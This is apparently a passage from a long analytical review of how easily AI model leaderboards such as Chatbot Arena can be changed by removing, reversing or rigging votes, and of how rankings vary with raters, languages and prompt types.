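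No reasonable rule for ranking three or more options is immune to strategic voting either. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that implies this. Some rules are harder to manipulate than others, though. The paper treats each task in a benchmark as a voter and calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a benchmark of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks when models were ranked by average win rate, which without ties gives the Borda order, and 12 under pairwise majority. These figures favour the Borda count, but they cover only a developer who improves its own model's results. They don't cover adding other models to the field, which can change a Borda order without changing anyone's vote.

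## How few votes must be removed or reversed to change a leader

Two research groups have searched public vote files for the smallest changes that alter a ranking. Huang and colleagues removed votes, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues also reversed votes, added new ones and removed whole models. Both groups used each vote's influence to decide which votes to change, then refitted the Bradley-Terry scores to check that the order had changed.

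### Removing votes

Huang and colleagues tested seven datasets of comparisons between AI models and two from professional sport. Four of the seven contain votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, which covers general conversation, and its specialised offshoots Vision Arena (questions about images), Search Arena (models that search the web) and WebDev Arena (building web pages). The fifth contains votes by 58 experts, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench, a fixed set of multi-turn questions. The last two also cover Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, but with an AI model as the judge. The sports datasets cover ten leading tennis players and 50 basketball teams.

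| Record | Comparisons | Removals that change first place | Share of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
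| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The percentages differ by a factor of almost 800, but the number of removals differs only by a factor of 46. Percentages tend to be higher for small records. Removing six matches changes the leader in tennis, but those matches make up 2.2% of the record, which makes the ranking look sturdier. The basketball figure may be too high. Fourteen of the 17 removed entries form pairs of neighbouring rows, which suggests that the file lists each game twice and that removing about ten games was enough.

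Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as easy to change. Deleting one vote for Gemini Pro over Mixtral-8x7B swapped the two models, which ranked 10th and 11th, and so changed the top ten. Changing the top three took 29 deletions, presumably because the scores there are further apart. Every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

Human and AI judges produced about equally fragile rankings. On Chatbot Arena, changing first place took removing two human votes or nine AI verdicts, while changing the top three took removing 29 human votes or 24 AI verdicts. In an earlier version of the analysis that left out ties, changing first place took removing nine human votes or four AI verdicts. With counts this small, which type of judge looks less fragile can depend on how ties are treated. On MT-Bench, the AI-judged ranking was more fragile.

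### The two decisive votes

Both of the decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets. One user asked how to write Python classes that can be installed with a standard tool, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, the 22nd-ranked model, although it stopped mid-word. Another asked for creative C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, although most of the projects had little to do with C++.

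Removing two votes that GPT-4-0125-preview had lost swapped it with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top of the ranking. Huang and colleagues contradict themselves about which of the two led at the start. Deleting a model's losses can only help it, which suggests that GPT-4-0125-preview started second.

The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, which rated the GPT-4 answer as clearly better each time. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the work, co-author Tamara Broderick suggests that such voters may have mis-clicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

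The two votes may have been mistakes, but the search would have picked upsets even if every voter had been careful, because upsets have the most influence on the fit. A strong model with thousands of votes will lose some of them to weak models. Someone who wanted a brief outline could sensibly have preferred Vicuna's shorter answer. Any other loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13B would have had the same influence, because the fit ignores the content of the prompts and answers.

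Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, so that hesitant votes can count for less in the fitted ranking. This would do little about mis-clicks, since people who press the wrong button may be sure of their choice.

### Reversing and adding votes

Removing an expected win has almost no effect on a model's score. But reversing a vote changes the model's number of wins by one, however predictable the result was, so reversing an expected win is as useful as reversing a surprising one.

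Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted how many changes of each kind were needed to replace the leader. They stopped searching at 5% of each record, and a dash in the table means they found no way to replace the leader within that limit. They added votes in several ways. In the most powerful, they could choose both the pair of models and the winner. In the weakest, they could choose only the pair, and the higher-scored model always won.

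| Record | Remove | Reverse | Add, winner chosen | Add, favourite wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 | 22 |
| Basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 | 77 |
| Tennis | 6 | 3 | 9 | – |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | – | – |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | – | – |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 46 | – | – |

Changing the leader usually took half to two thirds as many reversals as removals. This is about what the formula for one vote's pull predicts, because a vote between two nearly equal models has a surprise of about one half, so reversing it has about twice the effect of removing it.

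Adding votes could change the leader even when the favourite won every added vote. On Chatbot Arena, nine such votes were enough. A model that the fit gives an 80% chance of winning still gains slightly in score when it wins, because it gets a full win and the fit predicted only 0.8 of one. Whoever chooses which models are compared can therefore influence a very close contest without changing the result of any comparison.

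The dashes in the columns for added votes probably make those rankings look more secure than they are. On Vision Arena, removing 50 votes was enough to change the leader. Adding a win by the runner-up over the leader should shift the gap between them at least as much as removing a vote, so adding about 50 such wins should also be enough. But the search apparently considers each pairing and result only once. If so, it would run out of useful votes on leaderboards with few models, and the dashes would reflect that limit rather than a secure ranking.

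#### Effects on the whole order

A few well-chosen vote changes can replace a leader while leaving most of the ranking unchanged. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, which equals 1 when no pairs swap. On Chatbot Arena, 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage lowered tau to about 0.985, and 30 removals lowered it to about 0.994. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so about 15 pairs swapped after the reversals and about six after the removals. The same number of random changes had almost no effect.

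Rankings were less stable when few comparisons linked the competitors. On WebDev Arena, reversing votes lowered tau to about 0.65, so more than a sixth of the pairs swapped order. In tennis, 30 reversals brought tau close to zero, but that was more than a tenth of all the matches.

Removing a whole model, as happens when a provider retires one, changed Chatbot Arena's order more. For each record, the researchers deleted every vote on the model whose removal they expected to change the order most. On Chatbot Arena, this removed 6.2% of the votes and moved 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. It also made five changes to the membership of the top ten. In basketball, removing a team with only 0.5% of the games moved 27 of the other teams, one of them by 13 places. On MT-Bench, no other model moved, although the deletion removed 30% of the votes.

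The ten-place move is much larger than the shift of up to three places that Fleisig and colleagues found when they removed a single model from a different set of Arena votes. But Oyarhoseini and colleagues report no comparison with random removal, so some of the movement may come from having fewer votes.

### Why the two audits give different counts

The two audits needed the same number of removals to change the leader in three of their seven shared records: 9 in the AI-judged Chatbot Arena, 92 in MT-Bench with human raters and 6 in tennis. In the other four, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed more removals than Huang and colleagues: 5 versus 2 in Chatbot Arena, 24 versus 17 in basketball, 50 versus 28 in Vision Arena and 179 versus 18 in WebDev Arena.

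The appendices do not explain these differences, but they make some causes unlikely. Ties are an unlikely cause because both groups give them the same weight, and the counts also differ for basketball, which has no ties. Both groups also allow the removal of votes between any two models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues do adjust each vote's influence for how strongly the fit depends on it, but this makes little difference when every model has many votes.

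The lead on Chatbot Arena is so small that a minor difference in how the groups prepared the data could explain why the two counts differ. Leaving out ties raised Huang and colleagues' count from two to nine, so "fewer than ten" is a safer summary than "two".

The WebDev Arena difference is too large for that explanation. The 12 reversals that Oyarhoseini and colleagues found should correspond to roughly 24 removals, which is much closer to 18 than to 179. But 18 conflicts with Huang and colleagues' report that the WebDev leader had to share first place under the confidence-interval rule only after 160 removals. If 18 removals put another model ahead, the leader's interval would no longer lie wholly above that model's, so the two would already share first place.

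Perhaps the counts refer to different challengers. Each removal changes the score of a model with few votes by a lot, so deleting 18 of its losses might lift it from well down the ranking to the top. A runner-up with thousands of votes would need many more removals to draw level with the leader. Huang and colleagues list the 18 votes by row number, so anyone with the file could delete them, refit the scores and see which model comes first.

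### The near-tie objection

Two models with almost equal scores can swap places after almost any change to the data. The audits may show only that the leading models are nearly tied, which a confidence interval would already show.

For first place on Chatbot Arena, the objection is correct. Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, repeated this 100 times, and found that the leader stayed first in 77 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. These results give a rough idea of the size of the lead. If a share α of the votes disappears at random, then

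typical shift in the gap ≈ standard error of the gap × √(α / (1 − α))

For α = 1%, the typical shift is a tenth of a standard error. The leader lost first place in 23 of 100 trials, which implies that it was only about 0.07 standard errors ahead. With no other evidence, a lead that small means there is about a 53% chance that the leader is the better model. The two models were successive previews of the same product, so a near tie is unsurprising.

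In every other record, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. Huang and colleagues cite the contrast between random and worst-case removal as evidence that the two tests measure different things. That is correct, but surviving the random test is weak evidence that a lead is real. By the same formula, a lead of 0.3 standard errors would survive all 100 trials nearly nine times in ten, even though it is far below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

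#### Taking out the close rivals

Huang and colleagues also tested the objection by removing the leader's closest rivals. After they deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 further removals to change the leader. After they deleted every vote involving the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63, about 30 times as many as with those rivals included. The closeness between the leader and its rivals therefore explains most of the headline result.

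Sixty-three votes are only 0.1% of the record, but most votes among 64 models have little effect on first place. Each model has about 1,800 votes on average. Deleting the rivals also deleted the leader's votes against them, which made its score easier to change. The earlier calculation gave about 80 removals to overturn a just-significant lead between two models with 4,000 votes each.

#### Rankings that use confidence intervals

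Ranking models by confidence intervals does not remove the sensitivity. Huang and colleagues repeated the search with the older Arena rule, under which a model shares first place unless another model's interval lies entirely above its own. Removing 29 votes from Chatbot Arena, 25 from Search Arena or 125 from Vision Arena added another model to those in first place.

Sharing first place is a weaker change than replacing the leader. On Search Arena, removing 25 votes let another model share first place, but replacing the leader took 61. Under any ranking rule with a cut-off, a model can fall just outside it, and changing a few votes is then enough to bring that model in.

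Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test, which required the lower-ranked model's whole interval to end up above the other's. For each record, they tested the pair of neighbouring models for which this looked easiest.

| Record | Places tested | Removals to swap the scores | Removals to separate the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22nd and 23rd | 2 | 19 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 31st and 32nd | 1 | 31 |
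| Vision Arena | 14th and 15th | 4 | 43 |
| WebDev Arena | 12th and 13th | 3 | 342 |
| MT-Bench | 2nd and 3rd | 13 | 62 |
| Basketball | 8th and 9th | 2 | 46 |
| Tennis | 8th and 9th | 1 | none within 5% |

Across removals, reversals and additions, the harder test took on average 13 times as many changes as a plain swap. Nineteen votes is still a small number to turn a near tie into what looks like a significant lead. But none of the pairs tested included the leader, and choosing the easiest pair makes the rankings look more fragile than they typically are.

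#### What a small count means

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, a slide deck by Huang, Shen and colleagues, cites a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. This rule doesn't suit arenas. Tennis passes even though its leader depends on six matches, while basketball fails despite having tens of thousands of games. Votes between other models add to the total without making the leader much harder to displace, so an arena can fail just by listing many models. Comparing the number of removals with the number of votes the two leading models received is more informative.

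The critics are right that the two-vote result adds little to an ordinary confidence interval, which also indicates whether similar votes would probably produce the same leader.

The audits are still useful because real votes may not meet the assumptions behind the intervals. Huang and colleagues point out that bootstrap intervals treat votes as independent draws from one population, whereas the same person, or people of a similar type, may cast several votes in an arena. The true uncertainty can then be larger than the interval suggests. A removal count does not depend on that assumption. It also shows how many votes would have to be wrong in the same direction to produce the wrong leader. Careless mistakes tend to hurt both rivals and partly cancel out, so 30 of them are much less likely to do this than 30 votes from people who all favour the same model.

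MIT quotes Broderick's warning that if first place depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume that the top model will consistently do better in use. The warning applies to any near tie, but a company cannot recognize a near tie if it sees only the order of the models.

### Why MT-Bench looks sturdier

Changing the leader took 92 vote removals in MT-Bench and two in Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully written questions, many of which test reasoning, mathematics or following instructions. Clearer questions and more skilled raters could produce more decisive votes. Ties make up about 23% of votes in MT-Bench and 31% in Chatbot Arena, a difference that fits this explanation but is not large.

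Other results in the audits suggest that the gap between the leading models matters more than expert raters or good questions. The top place in the basketball ranking is almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though basketball has no raters who could misjudge a result. On MT-Bench, removing 13 votes was enough to swap the second- and third-placed models, although the same experts had judged them on the same questions as the top model.

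GPT-4 had a clearer lead on MT-Bench than the top model had on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, it won 63% of its decisive votes against the runner-up, Claude-v1. On Chatbot Arena, the leader won 55% of its decisive votes against the second-placed model, and results against other models reduced its overall lead to almost nothing. When the second- to fifth-placed models were excluded, changing the leader on Chatbot Arena required removing 63 votes, not far from the 92 required on MT-Bench.

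MT-Bench also has few models, so a larger share of its votes affects first place. This makes its ranking look more robust when measured by the percentage of votes needed to change the leader. One model appeared in 30% of MT-Bench's votes, whereas the most influential model on Chatbot Arena appeared in 6%.

When AI judged the answers instead of humans, changing the leader took 40 removals on MT-Bench and nine on Chatbot Arena, so expert raters can't be the whole explanation for the difference. The two records also differ in their questions and models, and either could have produced the wider gap in scores. Good raters may still matter indirectly if they notice real differences that casual voters miss and so widen the gaps between scores. Testing this would require experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same answers, and neither audit included such a test.

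The Chatbot Arena file is also small and old, with 57,477 votes and GPT-4 previews from November 2023 and January 2024 as its leaders. Later leaderboards have different models, score gaps and numbers of votes, so the search would have to be run again to show whether the two-vote result applies to them.

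## How rankings change with the raters and the prompts

Careless votes can produce the same even splits as honest disagreement, but the noise they add shrinks as votes accumulate.

### What careless votes do

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting in a public dataset of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models. They treated the recorded votes as correct, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random results, and refitted the scores. They checked the new ranks of three arbitrarily chosen models.

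| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% of votes random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Movement in both directions is expected, because random votes favour no model. If a tenth of votes become coin tosses, a model that won 70% of its votes now wins 68%, and one that won 30% wins 32%. The gaps shrink, but models with similar opponents keep their order on average, and any swaps are due to chance.

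Each model in this record has about 1,800 votes, so its score has a standard error of roughly 9 Elo points. Randomising a tenth of those votes typically shifts the score by about another 4 points. A model can therefore move five places in the crowded middle of a ranking because of a small change in score, which ordinary confidence intervals would already cover. With ten times as many votes and the same share of careless voters, the noise would fall to about a third of its current level.

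Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes are careless, and Zhao and colleagues found no studies of how attentive its visitors are. Consistent bias from careless voters would do more harm than random clicking. People who skim and pick the longer answer favour the same models every time, and collecting more votes doesn't cancel that out.

### Telling carelessness from taste

An arena could try to filter out votes that conflict with what most people think, but this works only if careful people agree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge four models' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and rated five aspects of the answers, including reasoning and writing style. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, 17 of the 20 scores were below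 12, and five of those were below zero. Four students are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that on open questions the filter would remove many honest votes.

Looking for careless people may work better than looking for careless votes, because someone's votes across many prompts should roughly follow the overall order. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, built this idea into the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each rater k a sensitivity θ_k:

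P(rater k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_k × (s_i − s_j)))

A rater with a high θ nearly always picks the higher-scored model. A rater with θ near zero picks at random, and one with a negative θ tends to pick the lower-scored model. The method estimates each rater's θ together with the model scores, so erratic raters count for less. In simulations with disturbed raters, it identified the anomalous raters and cut the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of the level under online Elo. Some of that gain probably comes from replacing online Elo with a joint fit, a change Arena made in 2023.

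θ measures agreement with the majority, so someone who reads every answer closely but has the opposite preferences to most voters also gets a negative θ. Liu and colleagues propose to warn or exclude such raters. Excluding them would make the ranking more stable, but partly by removing a minority's preferences.

The method also needs many votes from each person, which arenas rarely get. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found in *Personalized Benchmarking* that only 115 of the 13,383 users in an early Arena release had cast at least 25 votes. They ranked the models separately for each of these 115 users and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with online Elo. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to capture most users' preferences.

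The votes are too few to support that conclusion. These users averaged 59 prompts, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six of a typical user's votes. A score fitted to six votes has a standard error of around 150 Elo points, which is enough to change the order of the models even if everyone had the same taste. Both correlations come from the same people's votes, so the difference between them must come from the scoring methods. A model that wins its only two votes has no finite Bradley-Terry score and can rank first, whereas online Elo moves it only slightly from its starting rating. A fairer test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the rankings from the two halves resemble each other more than they resemble the overall ranking.

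### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

Differences in taste are easier to study when several people judge the same answers. The public dataset MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, and two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used it to check whether the choice of rater pool changes the result.

How often experts and crowdworkers disagree on single comparisons depends heavily on the rule for combining split votes within each group. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so the rule often determines which answer counts as the experts' choice. The rule behind Jha's rankings chose answer A if either rater picked it, B if neither picked A but at least one picked B, and a tie only if both raters called a tie. Under that rule, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on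 29.8% of comparisons. But if the experts split between A and B while both crowdworkers chose B, the comparison is counted as a reversal even though one expert agreed with the crowdworkers.

Jha therefore prefers to count only the 2,885 comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. The pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these, and in another 14.4% one pool chose a winner while the other called a tie. Treating every split pool as a tie lowers the reversal rate to 2.5%, but only because the same reversals, about 265, are divided by all 10,461 comparisons.

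Even the 9.2% need not mean that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons were so close that everyone picked a winner at random. Each pool would be unanimous on a quarter of those, and in half of that quarter the two pools would pick opposite winners. This would produce about 260 reversals without any difference in taste.

A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar figures. In 246 comparisons where the benchmark's authors were unanimous and so were the experts they recruited, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

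The choice of rater pool also affects how closely AI judges appear to agree with people. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers had a much larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

### Why a short ranking looks stable

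In both datasets, the six models ranked in the same order whichever pool supplied the votes. Averaging explains much of this. Suppose 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons reverse when experts replace crowdworkers. If 46 reversals help the model and 46 hurt it, its win rate doesn't change. If 55 help and 37 hurt, its win rate rises by only 1.8 percentage points.

Jha measured shifts of about that size. Changing the pool moved the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly one point, so the pools probably differ a little on average.

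Whether such shifts change the order depends on how far apart the models are. For two models, the standard deviation of the difference between their shifts is 2.6 points. Jha kept this figure fixed and imagined more models spread evenly over the same range of win rates. If q is the chance that a neighbouring pair swaps and K is the number of models, then

chance that the order changes = 1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1)

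| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 99.9% |

Adding models to a ranking narrows the gaps between them and creates more pairs that could swap, so the chance that at least one pair swaps rises quickly. The stable six-model rankings are therefore poor evidence that a long leaderboard would keep its order with different raters.

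The 86% is a rough extrapolation, though. Jha supports it by resampling the real MultiPref comparisons, which also changed the order 28% of the time. But the real models are not evenly spaced, and the same formula gives two that are only 0.8 points apart a 38% chance of swapping. A ranking can't be less likely to change than one of its pairs, so the match at 28% looks like a coincidence. The test is also easy to fail, since even redrawing votes from the same pool would swap some neighbours in a 20-model ranking.

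### Age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, looked for traits that divide voters. They work at Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies. For their project, HUMAINE, which covered 28 models, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They weighted the results to match census figures. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then compared the models.

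The statistical model behind the ranking gives each AI model an overall score, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. Because it estimates all the adjustments together, it can attribute a young Democrat's preference to age or to politics, depending on what other young people and other Democrats chose. It also pulls adjustments based on few votes towards zero.

Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, did better among older people.

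Some of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups for all three traits had similar numbers of comparisons (1,848 to 2,636 each), so chance doesn't easily explain why age had nearly twice the effect of politics.

It is less clear whether older and younger people would judge the same answers differently, because HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics. A 60-year-old asking about medication may need different things from a model than a 20-year-old asking about football. HUMAINE does show how each group ranks models for its own uses, which is what matters to someone choosing a model for that group. In MultiPref, everyone judged the same answers, but the raters differed mainly in expertise.

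HUMAINE's design separates the effect of who votes from the effect of what they are asked. After each conversation, participants picked a winner overall and on each of four qualities. The same people judged the same conversations, yet Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning and eighth for communication style. In an arena where voters pick only the better answer, each voter decides how much each quality counts.

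The results cover only two countries, although Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes expanding the rater pool to the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East, North Africa and Chinese expatriates.

### Languages and tasks

Recent Arena releases include the language and topic of each prompt but don't identify the voter. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used one of these releases, which has 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, in 116 languages.

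Arena's overall ranking and HUMAINE's both put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but they disagree about the models below it. DeepSeek V3 came second in HUMAINE, ahead of Grok 4. On Arena, Grok 4 came third and DeepSeek V3 was outside the top ten. The voters may explain the difference, since Arena's visitors choose to take part, while HUMAINE's were paid through Prolific and balanced by age, ethnicity and politics. But the prompts, conversation lengths and competing models also differed.

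Moondra and colleagues split the Arena votes by language, language family and task, and by combinations such as Arabic prompts about code. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to every group with at least 50 votes, which produced 388 rankings in addition to the global one.

They argue that the global ranking predicts individual votes poorly. It gave the actual winner a chance of 70% or more in only about a tenth of votes, and 72% of decisive votes cancelled out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. Neither figure shows lasting disagreement among voters. When two models split 100 votes 64 to 36, the 36 losing votes cancel 36 of the winning ones, so 72% of the votes cancel out. A gap of 100 Elo points produces that split even if all voters share one standard, and no ranking of the two models could then justify more than 64% confidence in predicting a vote.

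#### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small set of rankings. They count a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. A simple algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. At one threshold, five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

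The 96% is much less impressive than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it correctly. If five rankings each made confident but random predictions, all five would be wrong about a given vote only one time in 32, so together they would cover about 97% of votes.

The rankings the algorithm chose look somewhat like that. At a threshold of 65%, they came from Thai prompts, Dutch prompts about creativity, Japanese prompts about mathematics, Arabic prompts about code and Romanian prompts about specialist knowledge. Small groups tend to produce extreme scores, because a model can win or lose all of its few votes, and extreme scores lead to confident predictions. In the group of Italian creative-writing prompts, the fit ranked four models even though no vote linked one pair to the other. The researchers also tested the rankings on the same votes they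 had used to fit and select them.

#### Evidence from held-out votes

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that language matters. The researchers set aside a fifth of the Arena votes for testing. They started from the maximal lottery, which picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival beats the pick more than half the time. On all the votes together, the lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model beat it in a majority of direct votes.

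Their robust lottery instead sets the probabilities to protect whichever language group would do worst. It split the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On the votes kept for testing, it raised win rates for the worst-off groups and lowered them slightly for the groups that had done best. If the differences between languages had been only noise, the improvement would probably not have carried over to these new votes.

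Khalaf and colleagues also measured how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, preferred different models from the same pair. The groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time on the five most divided pairs, usually because English prompts favoured one model and prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian favoured the other. Chance inflates these figures somewhat because the pairs were selected for having the most disagreement.

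Rankings can differ between languages even if speakers of those languages have the same tastes, because a model may write worse Polish than English. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a model for Polish users should look at votes on Polish prompts, provided there are enough of them.

### Minorities missing from the top

Separate rankings help only groups that an arena can identify. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, instead want a single ranking whose top places serve every large group of users, including groups that nobody has named. Their test is local stability. A top-k set is locally stable if, for every model a outside it,

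share of users who prefer a to all k models in the set ≤ 1/k

A ranking passes if its top-k set is stable for every k. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from A to F and the other 40% rank them from F to A. A Bradley-Terry fit puts them in the order A to F. The limit for the top three is 33%, but 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C, so that set is not stable. Replacing C with F makes it stable.

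The vote totals for each pair aren't enough to detect this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct another population that splits its votes in exactly the same way on every pair, but in which everyone's favourite is A, B or C. Both populations produce the same Bradley-Terry ranking, but its top three serves only the second population well.

#### The test on Arena data

To test Arena's method, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters from a 2025 release. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and treated each category's Bradley-Terry ranking as the typical taste of one group. Each simulated voter received a randomly altered copy of a group's ranking. With small alterations, the top four and the top five of the Bradley-Terry ranking both failed. With larger alterations, only the top five failed. With the largest, which nearly erased the differences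 between groups, every top-k set passed.

The failures come from the two largest categories, which together have 30% of the simulated voters. The published rankings for both categories put an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while the overall ranking puts it sixth. That 30% share is within the 33% limit for a top three but above the limits of 25% for a top four and 20% for a top five.

This exclusion is mild, because the model ranked first overall was the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would probably have suited most of those voters nearly as well as the preview. Local stability counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The groups are also categories of prompt, and one person may ask about both code and poetry, so the simulation doesn't show that Arena's ranking leaves out any actual group of people.

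#### The proposed method and its cost

The proposed method builds a ranking in rounds. In each round, sampled users compare selected models, and the method identifies the users who don't like any model chosen so far and adds one that suits many of them. Models are ranked in the order they are added. Another version chooses whole sets of models, each twice as large as the last, and places the sets one after another in the ranking.

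Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for the version with doubling sets, at most about 64/k of users prefer an outside model to every model in the top k. This bound is uninformative for a top ten, because 64/10 is more than 100%. But in the Arena simulation, both versions stayed within the much stricter limit of 1/k for every k.

The method needs more votes from each user than arenas usually get. In one run, the version that adds models one at a time sampled 74,150 users, with a median of 5 votes each and a maximum of 45. The version with doubling sets sampled 39,080 users, with a median of 24 votes each and a maximum of 95. In the Arena release that Gârbacea and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of users had cast 25 votes or more. The site would also have to choose each pair of models based on the user's earlier answers.

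The method also assumes that a user who prefers one model to another does so for every prompt, and that every vote reflects a real preference. A person who clicks at random would therefore appear to have unusual tastes that the ranking fails to reflect.

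## Simulated manipulation by voters and model providers

Careless votes push models both up and down, so much of their effect cancels out, but someone who wants to promote one model can make every vote push the same way. Providers can also influence a ranking without voting, by choosing which models to submit. Several research groups have simulated such tactics using Arena's published votes or scores, without interfering with a live ranking.

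To rig votes, a voter has to know which models wrote the answers. Arena hides the names, but attackers can often recognise the models from what they write. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports the same for models that generate images. Most of the simulated voting attacks assume that attackers can identify the models.

### Voting only when the target appears

The simplest attacker votes for one target model whenever it appears and skips every other comparison. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack on about 1.7 million Arena votes in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Their group included members of the Arena team and is not the Huang group that searched for decisive votes. They counted the votes the attacker casts separately from the comparisons the attacker has to view.

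| Target model | Move | Votes cast | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 109th | 861 | 55,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 79th | 1,246 | 80,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker has to view so many comparisons because, with 129 models, any one of them appears in only about one comparison in 65.

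In the LLaMA-13B simulations, the attacker always recognises the model, and in those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attacker does so with 95% accuracy. Occasional mistakes make little difference. At 90% accuracy, moving LLaMA-13B up 50 places takes 1,383 votes instead of 1,246.

Moving LLaMA-13B up one rank took 126 rigged votes, but each of the next 49 ranks took only about 23, presumably because the models above it were closer together in score. LLaMA-13B started with 2,443 votes, so by the end of its climb a third of its record was fraudulent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with 47,703 votes, so each new one moved its score much less. Taking it to first place required more rigged votes than LLaMA-13B's climb, but they made up only 6% of its record.

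Voting against a model works too. Pushing the leader, ChatGPT-4o, down to second place took 557 votes.

### Voting on every comparison

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves about 98% of the comparisons unused. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes between two other models can also help the target, because all the models' scores are estimated together.

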